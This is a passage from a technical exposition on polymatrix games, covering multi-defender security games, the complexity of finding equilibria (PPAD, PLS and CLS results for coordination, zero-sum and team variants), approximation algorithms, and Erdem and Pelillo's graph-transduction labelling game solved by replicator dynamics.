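In the polymatrix game, each inspector cares only about her own catches, whereas police units usually share a goal and communicate by radio. *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) models several units that try to intercept a fleeing criminal on a road network as a single decision maker. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does the same with a team of defenders who each block one road. The attacker loses if any of the blocked roads is on his path.

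Coordination is worth something even in the small example. Let two units watch any of the five exits:

| Arrangement | Chance that a given evader is caught | Average catch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate districts | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both choose any exit at random, independently | 9/25 | 1.08 |
| Both choose together and never pick the same exit | 2/5 | 1.2 |

A team that chooses together is one player with ten actions, one for each pair of exits. The interaction graph is then a star with the team at its centre and constant-sum edges to the evaders, so the game is still in the class and the linear program still solves it.

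The drawback is the number of actions, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ for a team of 20 units at 100 exits. If only the exits matter, the team needs to consider only how often it watches each one, and the problem stays small. This shortcut doesn't work on a road network, where an attacker passes many places at which any unit could stop him. Zhuang and colleagues therefore train neural networks that build an action one step at a time, without listing every action. Like the three-line linear program, their method aims to bring the players' total gain from switching strategies to zero, but it lacks the program's guarantee of success.

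Samanta and colleagues find the criminal's best route with a standard shortest-path algorithm. His chance of escape is the product of his chances of getting past each place on the route, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Multiplying the chances treats the places as independent, which can be badly wrong. In the up-and-down example from Černý and colleagues, an attacker who goes up once and down once has a 1/2 chance of getting past each point, so the product is 1/4, but his true chance of escape is 0.

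### Plans that the evaders can watch

Most security models are Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker studies it before he acts. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the attacker can then respond without knowing the defender's payoffs, whereas in a simultaneous game he needs them to predict what she will do. The order of play doesn't affect the defender's best strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can affect it greatly when there are several inspectors.

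Suppose A publicly commits to watching exit 1 with probability 0.3 and exit 2 with probability 0.7. Exit 1 is now the evaders' best choice, so all three use it, and A catches 0.9 of them on average, up from none. B can draw them back by watching one of her own exits with probability 0.29. The inspectors keep lowering these probabilities in turn until each leaves an exit unwatched and all the evaders escape.

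This happens because the game rewards inspectors for catching evaders without penalising them for letting evaders through. The temptation disappears if an inspector loses 1 whenever an evader escapes through her district and gets 0 when she catches him. Every edge is then zero-sum without any adjustment. If everyone moves at the same time, the equilibria are the same as before, because the change subtracts an amount from the inspectors' payoffs that depends only on the evaders' choices. B now expects −2 instead of 1. But no inspector gains by attracting evaders any more, so the model's solution is sensible even for inspectors who publish their plans.

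A more basic problem is that an equilibrium may not exist when defenders commit separately. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), each defender protects her own targets from a common attacker, and the only possible equilibrium is one in which all the defenders protect all their targets with certainty. Nash's theorem does not apply because a slight change in one defender's coverage can send the attacker to another defender's target, so payoffs change discontinuously.

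*Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) shows that an equilibrium may also fail to exist when defenders use schedules, such as a patrol that covers several targets in one round. An equilibrium does exist if a defender may always cover only part of a schedule, and with two defenders it can be computed in polynomial time.

### Exits that get harder to use

An evader game may also change from round to round. Park and colleagues give the example of a target whose protection grows with the number of past attacks. Whether the game keeps its pairwise structure depends on how the protection grows. Suppose that after each round the authorities pick one evader at random and lock the exit he used. The next state then depends on one player's action at a time, as Park and colleagues' condition requires, provided that edges without payoffs join the evaders to each other. If the authorities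 instead lock every exit that anyone used, the next state depends on all the evaders' choices together, and the game loses its pairwise structure.

### Deployed systems

No deployed security system appears to use a zero-sum polymatrix game. The well-known deployments all use Stackelberg games between one defender and an attacker. Sinha and colleagues list ARMOR, which has randomised road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007, IRIS, which has scheduled US Federal Air Marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports. They also describe PAWS, which plans patrols against poachers and was tested in Malaysia and Uganda. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) names the first three as the main deployments and puts the savings to the US government at more than $100 million.

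These systems don't fit the evader game well. In each, a single agency controls all the guards, so there are no rival inspectors to place on a graph. The agency also has to assume that attackers watch its patrols and value the targets differently from the agency. The evader game would fit better where several authorities guard separate borders, each is responsible for its own, and many people try to cross independently.

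## Which changes to the game make it hard to solve

The linear program works only if payoffs come from games between pairs of players and the total payoff is the same in every outcome. If the total varies, how hard the polymatrix game is to solve depends on the games on its edges. Some seemingly harmless changes make finding an equilibrium PPAD-complete, as hard as in a general game. With other changes, there is still a method that works well in practice or finds an approximate equilibrium quickly.

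### Edges that are zero-sum up to scale

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever the players change their mixed strategies, either both payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that every such game can be made zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by some positive number and adding a constant. A single strictly competitive edge, on its own, is therefore as easy to solve as a zero-sum one.

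In a network, each player needs one weight that works on all of her edges, and every edge fixes the ratio between the weights of its two players. If the graph has no cycles, suitable weights always exist, because we can give any player the weight 1 and work outwards from her, one edge at a time. The weighted game is constant-sum, so the linear program solves it. If the graph has a cycle, the ratios along it may be inconsistent, and then no suitable weights exist.

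The simplest contradiction uses two edges between the same two players. Take any payoff matrix A. Let one edge pay 2A to the row player and −A to the column player, and let the other edge pay −A and 2A. The first edge becomes zero-sum if the column player's weight is twice the row player's, and the second if it is half. The two edges together pay

2A − A = A to the row player,  −A + 2A = A to the column player.

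Adding the two games of pure conflict gives a coordination game, in which both players always receive the same payoff.

A polymatrix game allows only one edge per pair of players, so Cai and Daskalakis replace each player with two copies and force both copies to play the same probabilities. Player u becomes u₀ and u₁, and v becomes v₀ and v₁. The edges u₀–v₁ and u₁–v₀ have payoffs (2A, −A), and the edges u₀–v₀ and u₁–v₁ have payoffs (−A, 2A). Each copy has one edge of each kind, so its payoffs add up to A. No player weights make all four edges zero-sum, because if u₀ has weight 1, then v₁ needs 2, u₁ needs 4 and v₀ needs 8, and u₀ would then need 16.

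Strictly competitive edges can therefore simulate coordination edges, and zero-sum edges are already strictly competitive. So a network of strictly competitive edges is at least as hard to solve as a network that mixes coordination and zero-sum edges. Cai and Daskalakis proved that both problems are PPAD-complete.

### Mixing coordination and zero-sum edges

A coordination game on its own is easy to solve, because the outcome with the highest payoff is an equilibrium. But the optimal solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, and the equilibria of a coordination game may not. For example, if two players both earn 1 when their coins match and 0 when they differ, the only equilibria are both choosing heads, both choosing tails and both tossing fair coins, which do not form a convex set.

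Every two-player game is the sum of a coordination game and a zero-sum game. Suppose an outcome pays x to the row player and y to the column player. In the coordination part both receive (x + y)/2, and in the zero-sum part the column player pays the row player (x − y)/2. For the Battle of the Sexes, with the wife's payoff first:

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Coordination part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
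| Both at the opera | 3, 2 | 5/2, 5/2 | 1/2, −1/2 |
| Both at the football | 2, 3 | 5/2, 5/2 | −1/2, 1/2 |
| Apart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If two players could share both a zero-sum edge and a coordination edge, these networks would include every polymatrix game. Finding an equilibrium of a general polymatrix game is PPAD-complete even when every player has only two actions. Cai and Daskalakis use copies of players to prove the same result when each pair shares at most one edge.

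### The copy gadget

Call the two actions 0 and 1. The gadget joins the copies u₀ and u₁ to a new player b, who plays a zero-sum game with each of them. With M standing for a large number, b's payoffs are:

| b's action | u₀ plays 0 | u₀ plays 1 | u₁ plays 0 | u₁ plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | M | 0 | −2M | −M |
| **1** | −2M | −M | M | 0 |

In effect, b guesses which copy is playing 0, choosing 0 for u₀ and 1 for u₁. If both copies choose the same action, b loses M whatever she does. If they choose different actions, she loses nothing when she guesses right and 2M when she guesses wrong.

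Let x and y be the probabilities with which u₀ and u₁ play 0. Then b earns M(x − y) − M from action 0 and M(y − x) − M from action 1. Suppose x > y in some equilibrium. Then b plays 0 for certain, so u₀ loses M to b when she plays 0 and nothing when she plays 1. If M is larger than anything she could gain on her other edges, she plays 1 for certain. But then x = 0, which contradicts x > y. The same argument with u₀ and u₁ swapped rules out y > x, so x = y in every equilibrium.

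The gadget must also leave the copies free to choose as the original player would. If b plays 0 with probability r, then choosing 0 instead of 1 earns u₀ an extra M(1 − 2r) from b and earns u₁ an extra −M(1 − 2r). Let D be the extra payoff a copy gets from her other edges by choosing 0 instead of 1, which is the same for both copies. There are three cases.

- If the copies mix, both are indifferent, so D + M(1 − 2r) and D − M(1 − 2r) are both 0. Hence D = 0.
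- If they always play 0, both sums are at least 0. Adding them gives D ≥ 0.
- If they always play 1, both sums are at most 0, so D ≤ 0.

In each case, what the copies play is a best reply to the rest of the network.

The last step connects the copies of different players. For each edge between u and v in the original game, it puts the coordination part on u₀–v₀ and u₁–v₁, and the zero-sum part on u₀–v₁ and u₁–v₀. Since v₀ and v₁ play the same probabilities, each copy of u earns one coordination part and one zero-sum part, which add up to u's original payoff from that edge. The same holds for the copies of v. Any equilibrium of the new game therefore gives an equilibrium of the original one.

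The Battle of the Sexes becomes a game with six players and eight edges, with M = 19 by Cai and Daskalakis's formula. In general, a game with n players and e edges becomes one with 3n players and 2n + 4e edges. Because the new game is only a few times larger, a fast algorithm for mixed networks would solve every polymatrix game quickly.

### Coordination edges only

If a game has no zero-sum edges, so that the two players on each edge always receive the same payoff, it has an equilibrium in fixed actions. Let Φ be the sum of these shared payoffs, counting each edge once. When one player switches actions, only the payoffs on her own edges change, so Φ changes by exactly her gain. If players who can gain by switching do so one at a time, Φ rises at every step. There are finitely many outcomes, so the process must stop, and it stops at an equilibrium.

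Searching for an equilibrium in fixed actions by repeated improvement can take exponentially many steps. Cai and Daskalakis proved that finding such an equilibrium is PLS-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class PLS (polynomial local search). In a PLS problem, each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no better-scoring neighbour. For any candidate, a fast program either finds a better neighbour or establishes that there is none.

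The proof starts from the earlier max-cut game. Here, two neighbours who choose different sides each earn the weight of their edge, so Φ is the total weight of the edges between the sides. An equilibrium is a division that no player can improve by switching sides alone, and finding one is PLS-complete.

Players who ignore small gains stop switching much sooner. If they switch only for a gain of at least ε, then n players with at most d neighbours each and edge payoffs between −u and u make at most ndu/ε switches in total. For 20 players who all play each other, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 3,800 switches. When they stop, no player can gain 0.1 or more by switching.

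Allowing mixed strategies might have made exact equilibria easier to find, because it adds acceptable answers. Finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is in PPAD, and it is also in PLS because a pure equilibrium is a valid answer. The problem is therefore unlikely to be complete for either class, since one class would then contain the other. In 2011 Cai and Daskalakis took this as a sign that a fast algorithm might exist, but they left the question open.

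Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined a class for such problems in the same year, called CLS for continuous local search. In *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) recount a later theorem that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. They also give a basic example of a CLS-complete problem, which is to find a point where gradient descent would stop on a quadratic function of many variables, each between 0 and 1. Such a point, called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, need not be the minimum.

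Coordination games lead to almost the same problem. If every player has two actions and xᵢ is the probability that player i plays action 1, then Φ is a quadratic function of the xᵢ, and the equilibria are exactly the KKT points for minimising −Φ. The only difference is that Φ has no xᵢ² terms, because no player plays against herself.

This difference turned out not to help. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding an equilibrium of a coordination network is CLS-complete, even with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. This settles the 2011 question as far as complexity theory currently can, since a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if every problem in CLS has one. Nobody has ruled that out, but Fearnley and colleagues note that several cryptographic assumptions,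 including the hardness of learning with errors, imply that CLS is hard.

The missing squares were the main obstacle to the proof. For example, the function (x − 1/2)² has a single KKT point, x = 1/2. Replacing x² with a product of two copies, xy, removes the square and gives, up to a constant, a game in which both players earn 1/2 if exactly one of them plays action 1, and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, each player plays each action with probability 1/2, which gives the correct KKT point. In the other two equilibria, one player always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, so the copies disagree and don't give a value for x. The copy gadget would force the copies to agree, but it needs zero-sum edges.

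Anagnostides and colleagues instead build a game in which every equilibrium yields a solution to the original problem in one of two ways. They attach control players to copies of the problem. If a control player mixes, the payoffs force the copies attached to her to agree, and their common probabilities solve the problem. If no control player mixes, their fixed actions describe the end of a step-by-step search over a very fine grid, which also leads to a solution.

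The hard games need some payoffs to be enormously larger than others. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, point out that the problem is easy when the coefficients are small whole numbers, because every improving switch then raises Φ by at least 1. If 20 players are all joined and the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, Φ lies between 0 and 1,900, so the players reach an equilibrium after at most 1,900 switches. This argument gives no useful bound when payoffs between 0 and 1 have hundreds of decimal places. In practical models, a network with only coordination edges is therefore usually easy to solve, even though the general problem is CLS-complete.

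### Rival groups of friends

Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when the players form only three groups, with coordination games on the edges inside each group and zero-sum games on the edges between groups. This follows from the games that Cai and Daskalakis construct, in which the groups are the players of types u₀, u₁ and b.

The gadget needs at least three groups. The players u₀ and v₀ are friends and so share a group, but v₀ and u₁ are rivals, so u₁ must be in a second group. Player b is a rival of both u₀ and u₁, so it must be in a third. A fast algorithm for two groups also seemed plausible, because zero-sum games are easy to solve with two players and hard with three.

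If the members of each group could choose their actions together, the game would be an ordinary two-player zero-sum game between the groups. In a polymatrix game they choose separately, which can greatly reduce their payoffs. Suppose two friends each earn 1 if their coins match. Each also plays against the same rival, who wins 1/4 from a friend whose coin matches the rival's and loses 1/4 to a friend whose coin doesn't. In one equilibrium all three show heads, and each friend gets 3/4. In another, all three toss fair coins, and each friend gets 1/2. If the friends could share a single coin toss, they would always match without becoming predictable, and each would get 1. The set of equilibria is also not convex. Halfway between the two equilibria above, everyone shows heads with probability 3/4, and the rival would do better to show heads for certain.

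Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, studied two teams where the members of the second have no edges with each other. They proved that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete. Such games still allow a useful reformulation. As in the three-line linear program, give each member j of the second team a bound wⱼ that is at least the payoff of her best reply. The first team's strategies then solve

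minimise (sum of the bounds wⱼ) − (sum of the first team's payoffs on its internal edges, each edge counted once).

Any point where gradient descent stops gives an equilibrium. The point contains the first team's strategies, and the second team's strategies are the multipliers of the constraints on the bounds. The problem would be a linear program without the payoffs between members of the first team, which are the only payoffs that involve products of probabilities. For payoffs between −1 and 1, Hollender and colleagues obtain an ε-approximate equilibrium in time proportional to 1/ε² times a polynomial in the size of the game. Halving the error therefore takes four times as long, whereas a linear program can be solved more accurately with much less extra time.

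When both teams have internal edges, the problem is PPAD-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) and *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved this independently. It holds even for two players against two, and even when the permitted error is as large as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. A running time like that of Hollender and colleagues is therefore impossible here unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. Bernasconi and colleagues also prove hardness for large teams whose members have only two actions each.

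For team games in general, including those with interactions between three or more players, Anagnostides and colleagues summarise what is known by team size:

| Teams | Finding an equilibrium | Error at which the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | polynomial time | none (exact) |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | one over a polynomial |

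The middle row also applies to polymatrix games. In 2025 Anagnostides, Panageas, Sandholm and Yan proved CLS-hardness for games in which two players play against one and each player's payoff is a sum of pairwise payoffs.

To make do with two teams, the proofs need a copy gadget in which both copies are teammates and the player who compares them belongs to the other team. Hollender and colleagues had built one. Let x and x′ be the probabilities that the two copies play action 1, and y the probability that the rival does. The rival's payoff from the gadget is a large multiple of

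(x′ − (1 − 2η)x − η)(y − 1/2),

where η is tiny, and the copies want to make it small. If x′ is too high, the rival raises y, which pushes x′ down, and the reverse happens if it is too low. At an equilibrium x′ is therefore almost equal to x. The shift by η keeps x′ away from 0 and 1, so the rival's push exactly offsets whatever x′ would gain or lose elsewhere. The same push acts on x with the opposite sign, so x responds to the incentives of both copies.

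Both proofs then combine two problems already known to be PPAD-complete. One is to find consistent values for a logic circuit with loops. The other, called a linear variational inequality, is to find a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number has its own linear expression in all the numbers, and up to a small error it must be 0 if that expression is positive and 1 if it is negative. In every equilibrium of the game, either the circuit's values are consistent or the part of the game where they are inconsistent contains a solution to the variational inequality.

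This construction first produces products of three players' probabilities, which a polymatrix game cannot contain. Anagnostides and colleagues rewrite each product as a combination of cubes and approximate each cube with many of its tangent lines. An added player then chooses the right tangent, so only products of two probabilities remain. Two representatives on each team stand in for all of its members, as in the reduction of Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, and a side game makes them give weight to every member. It is an open question whether two-team games with a fixed number of players stay hard when the permitted error is a constant, such as 0.01.

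### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

If a game is in one of the hard classes, an approximate equilibrium may be good enough. Scaling each player's total payoff to lie between 0 and 1 makes errors comparable between games.

Polymatrix games are easier to approximate than general games. Under the assumption about End of the Line, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed error below 1 in general games for every number of players. Deng and colleagues cite a 2017 algorithm by Deligkas, Fearnley, Savani and Spirakis that achieves any fixed error above 1/2 in polymatrix games with any number of players. Deng and colleagues also cite Rubinstein's proof that some small fixed error is PPAD-hard to achieve in polymatrix games, even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

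With two actions per player, the gap between the errors achievable in polynomial time and those known to be hard is much narrower. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes equilibria with an error of 0.191, where the best earlier algorithm reached 0.2. Achieving an error below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088, is PPAD-hard. An error of 1/20 is PPAD-hard to achieve even if the graph is bipartite and no player has more than three neighbours (*Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition*, 2026). The complexity for errors between 0.088 and 0.191 is unknown.

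The 0.191 algorithm works out as many players' choices as it can and lets the others toss coins:

1. Fix a number p below 1/2. Nobody will play either action with a probability below p. At the start, every player is undecided.
2. Look for an undecided player who has the same best action whatever probabilities between p and 1 − p the other undecided players choose. She plays that action with probability 1 − p from now on.
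3. Repeat until there is no such player. Everyone who is still undecided tosses a fair coin.

Later decisions only narrow the possibilities that step 2 considered, so a decided player never has to revise her choice. She plays the wrong action with probability p, which lowers her payoff by at most 1, so she could gain at most p by switching.

For a player who stays undecided, let c be the difference between the payoffs of her two actions when all other undecided players toss fair coins. If those players could use any probabilities from 0 to 1, they could move this difference by some amount s in either direction. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so |c| + s is at most 1. With probabilities limited to the range from p to 1 − p, they can move it by only (1 − 2p)s. This must be enough to reach 0, or she would have been decided. Therefore

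|c| ≤ (1 − 2p)s ≤ (1 − 2p)(1 − |c|),

which gives |c| ≤ (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p). By tossing a fair coin she forgoes half of |c|, so she could gain at most (1 − 2p)/(4 − 4p). With p = 0 this bound would be 1/4. As p grows, the bound for undecided players falls and the bound for decided players rises. They meet at p = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191.

In an approximate equilibrium, a player can still use a bad action, as long as she uses it rarely. A well-supported approximate equilibrium is stricter: every action she ever uses must have a payoff within the allowed error of her best action's payoff. For two-action games, an algorithm from 2024 finds a well-supported equilibrium with an error of 1/3.

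One can also relax equilibrium by letting a few players be very dissatisfied instead of letting every player be slightly dissatisfied. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that in a large game where each player has a fixed number of actions and a payoff that depends on at most two others, roughly three quarters of the players or more can play exact best replies, with no guarantee for the rest.

If a game narrowly fails the check, the linear program can solve it approximately without any of these algorithms. If the game is at distance δ, as defined earlier, from a constant-sum polymatrix game, the linear program solves that nearby game exactly. In the original game, no player can gain more than 2δ by switching away from this solution, because the payoffs of staying and switching each differ by at most δ between the two games. The error is below 0.191 whenever δ is below about 0.095, and the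 method works for any number of actions.

In the table, path-following means methods like Howson's, which find an exact equilibrium of any polymatrix game but may take exponentially long.

| Edges | Best known method | Hardness |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with a constant total payoff | linear program | polynomial time |
| Strictly competitive, graph without cycles | rescale, then linear program | polynomial time |
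| Strictly competitive, any graph | path-following | PPAD-complete |
| Coordination and zero-sum, in any pattern | path-following | PPAD-complete |
| Two teams, both with internal edges | path-following | PPAD-complete |
| Two teams, one without internal edges | gradient descent, in time proportional to 1/ε² | CLS-complete |
| Coordination only, fixed actions | one switch at a time, fast for small whole-number payoffs | PLS-complete |
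| Coordination only, mixed strategies allowed | the same | CLS-complete |
| Any, approximate equilibrium | error just above 1/2, or 0.191 with two actions | PPAD-hard below 0.088, even with two actions |

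## Labelling data by graph transduction, a polymatrix game that is not zero-sum

The linear program does not work for networks of coordination games, but these networks are useful in machine learning, where people often have many data points and labels for only a few of them. Suppose a researcher has 4,000 images of handwritten digits and has labelled 20 by hand. She can build a graph by joining each image to the ones that look most like it and weighting each edge by similarity. Graph transduction infers the other 3,980 labels from this graph and the 20 known ones, assuming that similar points usually belong to the same class. It labels only the points in the graph, without learning a general rule for new ones.

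### The labelling game

Erdem and Pelillo (2012), in *Graph Transduction as a Non-Cooperative Game*, turn this task into a polymatrix game. Every data point is a player, and the possible labels are its actions. A point whose label is known has only that one action. On the edge between points i and j, each earns the weight wᵢⱼ if their labels agree and nothing otherwise, so the edge matrix is wᵢⱼ times the identity matrix. If xᵢₕ is the probability that point i takes label h, its expected payoff is

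pᵢ(x) = sum over neighbours j and labels h of wᵢⱼ xᵢₕ xⱼₕ.

In an equilibrium where every point plays a fixed action, each unlabelled point has the label with the most weight among its neighbours. Erdem and Pelillo call this a consistent labelling. If a point mixes, it gets the label it plays with the highest probability.

The idea grew out of constraint satisfaction. If all weights are 1, one could require both ends of every edge to have the same label. This fails if a stray edge connects two points with different known labels, directly or through other points, because no labelling then meets every requirement. In the game, the two ends of an edge may have different labels, but they then lose the weight of that edge from their payoffs.

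### Every edge between unlabelled points is a coordination game

If the weights are symmetric, so that wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ = w, both players on an edge receive the same payoff. Together they earn 2w when their labels agree and 0 when they differ. The four-cell identity from the earlier check would require 2w + 2w = 0 + 0, which fails unless w = 0. Neither adding a passive player nor rescaling the players' payoffs can therefore make the game zero-sum. Ota and Fujimoto define zero-sum and coordination polymatrix games with the same formula, except for one sign.

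Edges to labelled points do not break the zero-sum condition. A labelled point has only one action, so the identity holds automatically, and the point's own payoff influences no decision. If these were the only edges, the game would be easy to solve, because each unlabelled point would take the label with the most weight among its labelled neighbours. Zappella (2011), in *A Scalable Multiclass Algorithm for Node Classification*, tested this rule, a weighted majority vote, on images of handwritten digits joined to their 10 nearest neighbours. With labels on 0.5 per cent of the images, it mislabelled 84 per cent of the rest, because few images had a labelled neighbour. The full game mislabelled 14 per cent, because it also has edges between unlabelled points, which carry labels across the graph but break the zero-sum condition.

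### The linear program picks the wrong labels

A three-point graph shows what happens if someone applies the zero-sum linear program anyway. Point a has the known label 1. Points u and v are unlabelled, and each can take label 1 or 2. An edge of weight 2 joins a to u, and an edge of weight 1 joins u to v.

Point u earns at least 2 from label 1, because a always has that label, and at most 1 from label 2, so u takes label 1 in every equilibrium. The best reply for v is then also label 1, so the only equilibrium labels both points 1.

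The linear program minimises the sum of the players' best-reply payoffs:

| Label of u | Label of v | a earns | u earns | v earns | Total payoff | Sum of best-reply payoffs | Total gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The program reaches its optimum of 3 only by labelling both points 2. Minimising the sum of the best-reply payoffs minimises the total gain from switching only when the total payoff is fixed. Here the total payoff varies between 0 and 6, and the optimal labelling has a gain of 1 because its total payoff is lower. The objective therefore favours separating points that belong together.

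Removing a from the players and adding its influence directly to u's payoffs doesn't help, because the program then gives v label 2 and splits u evenly between the two labels.

The error is easy to detect afterwards, because at the program's solution the points earn 2 in total while the bounds add up to 3, so some point could still gain by switching.

### Finding an equilibrium by replicator updates

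Erdem and Pelillo use a rule from evolutionary game theory, the replicator dynamics. Every unlabelled point starts with the same probability for every label. In each round, the rule multiplies the probability of label h by the payoff that h would earn, divided by the point's current average payoff:

xᵢₕ(t + 1) = xᵢₕ(t) · pᵢ(h, x₋ᵢ(t)) / pᵢ(x(t))

In each round, labels with above-average payoffs gain probability and those with below-average payoffs lose it. With two labels, the odds of label 1 against label 2 are multiplied by the ratio of their payoffs. In the example, u begins with a payoff of 2 + 1/2 for label 1 and 1/2 for label 2, so its odds rise from 1 to 5. Point v's two labels have equal payoffs in the first round, because u starts with equal probability on both labels, so v's odds begin to shift towards label 1 only in the second round.

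| Round | Probability that u takes label 1 | Probability that v takes label 1 | Weight of agreeing edges, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 25/26 | 5/6 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 425/426 | 125/126 | 2.99 |

The even start matters because it gives every label a positive probability. The update rule only multiplies, so a label with probability 0 stays at 0. If the updates began at the wrong labelling, with both points at label 2, they would stay there even though it is not an equilibrium. If every label starts with a positive probability and the updates converge, the limit must be an equilibrium. Otherwise some label would have a payoff above the average at the limit, and its probability would keep growing by a factor above 1.

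An even start also helps to choose between equilibria. Suppose we swap the two weights in the example, so that the edge between a and u has weight 1 and the edge between u and v has weight 2. Labelling both points 2 is now also an equilibrium, because if u switched to label 1, it would lose 2 from v and gain only 1 from a. Nothing in the data supports label 2, and the updates still lead to label 1 from an even start.

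### The objective that the updates climb

The last column of the table is the potential Φ from coordination games, the sum of wᵢⱼ xᵢₕ xⱼₕ over all edges and labels, with each edge counted once. With symmetric weights, the payoff of label h to point i is the rate at which Φ rises with xᵢₕ. In the limit of small steps, Φ therefore grows at a rate equal to the sum, over the unlabelled points, of the variance of each point's payoffs across its labels. A variance is never negative, so Φ cannot fall. By an inequality Baum and Eagon proved in 1967, Φ cannot fall in the round-by-round version either, as long as no weight is negative.

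In the cyclic zero-sum game, by contrast, current play circled the equilibria for ever. *Preference graphs* (2025) explains that replicator dynamics converge to equilibria in fixed actions in games with a potential, but do not converge to equilibria in zero-sum games.

For fixed labels, Φ is the total weight of all edges minus the weight of the edges whose ends have different labels. The labelling with the highest Φ therefore minimises the total weight of the edges between classes. Finding it is the multiway cut problem, which is computationally hard with more than two labels. An equilibrium only has to be a labelling that no single point can improve by changing its own label. Erdem and Pelillo see it as an advantage of their approach that even a local optimum of Φ has a meaning as an equilibrium.

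They also write that an equilibrium in fixed actions may not exist when the data are noisy. With symmetric weights, such an equilibrium always exists, as in every coordination network. Only the strict version of the problem, in which all neighbours must agree, can lack a solution. Finding an exact equilibrium of a coordination network is CLS-complete in general, but on a graph whose weights are all 1, switching one point at a time reaches an equilibrium in no more steps than there are edges.

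The game is closely related to label propagation, a standard method that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty introduced in 2003. Label propagation minimises the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|² over all edges. Expanding the square gives

Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|² = Σ dᵢ|xᵢ|² − 2Φ,

where dᵢ is the total weight of point i's edges. Both methods reward agreement through Φ, but label propagation adds a penalty that is smallest when a point spreads its probability evenly. Erdem and Pelillo conclude that label propagation solves a transduction game with different payoffs. That game is not quite a polymatrix game in the sense used here, because the penalty makes each point play against itself.

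The two methods differ, for example, when u and v lie in a line between a point labelled 1 and a point labelled 2, with weight 2 on the outer edges and weight 1 on the middle edge. Label propagation gives label 1 a share of 3/4 at u and 1/4 at v. In the game's only equilibrium, u takes label 1 and v takes label 2, each with probability 1. The final labels are the same, but label propagation also gives a graded measure of confidence.

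### When the weights are not symmetric

Similarity weights can be asymmetric. One paper can cite another without being cited back, and standard scores for comparing proteins can depend on which protein comes first. The game's definition allows such weights, but i's payoff then depends on wᵢⱼ and j's on wⱼᵢ, so the points no longer share an objective and the updates are no longer guaranteed to converge. In the extreme case, i earns 1 for matching j while j loses 1 for matching i. This is matching pennies, where replicator dynamics with small steps circle the equilibrium.

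Sparse data can cause a more basic failure. If the weight wᵢⱼ is 1 when document i cites document j and 0 otherwise, a document that cites nothing earns 0 from every label, so the update rule divides zero by zero.

Negative weights, which reward two points for having different labels, can make a payoff negative, and the rule would then produce negative probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of a point's payoffs avoids this without changing its best replies, but it makes the updates slower.

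### The experiments of 2012

Erdem and Pelillo compared the game with the leading graph-based methods of the time in three groups of experiments. The first used similarities that they treated as symmetric, on four data sets:

| Data set | Contents | Points | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | handwritten digits 1 to 4 | 3,874 | 4 |
| YaleB | photographs of three people's faces | 1,755 | 3 |
| Scene | photographs of natural scenes | 2,688 | 8 |
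| 20-news | newsgroup articles on cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey | 3,970 | 4 |

They kept an edge from each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, with a weight that falls as the distance grows. These weights may not be symmetric, because an outlying point's neighbour may have 20 other points closer to it. The argument about Φ needs the graph to be symmetrised first, as Zappella did with his. They built nine graphs for each data set, varying how fast the weights fall, and ran 100 trials with up to 50 labelled points chosen at random. They also divided each weight by √(dᵢdⱼ), which reduces the influence of points with many strong ties. This improved the results, though they could not explain why.

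The experiments compared the game with label propagation, the local and global consistency method (LGC), the spectral graph transducer and Laplacian regularised least squares. Least squares made the fewest errors on YaleB and Scene but did badly on USPS and 20-news. The game was usually the best or second-best method. It did almost exactly as well as LGC on USPS, YaleB and Scene, and better on 20-news. The comparison was fair to the other methods, perhaps even generous, because the spectral and least-squares methods used whichever settings gave them the best average results.

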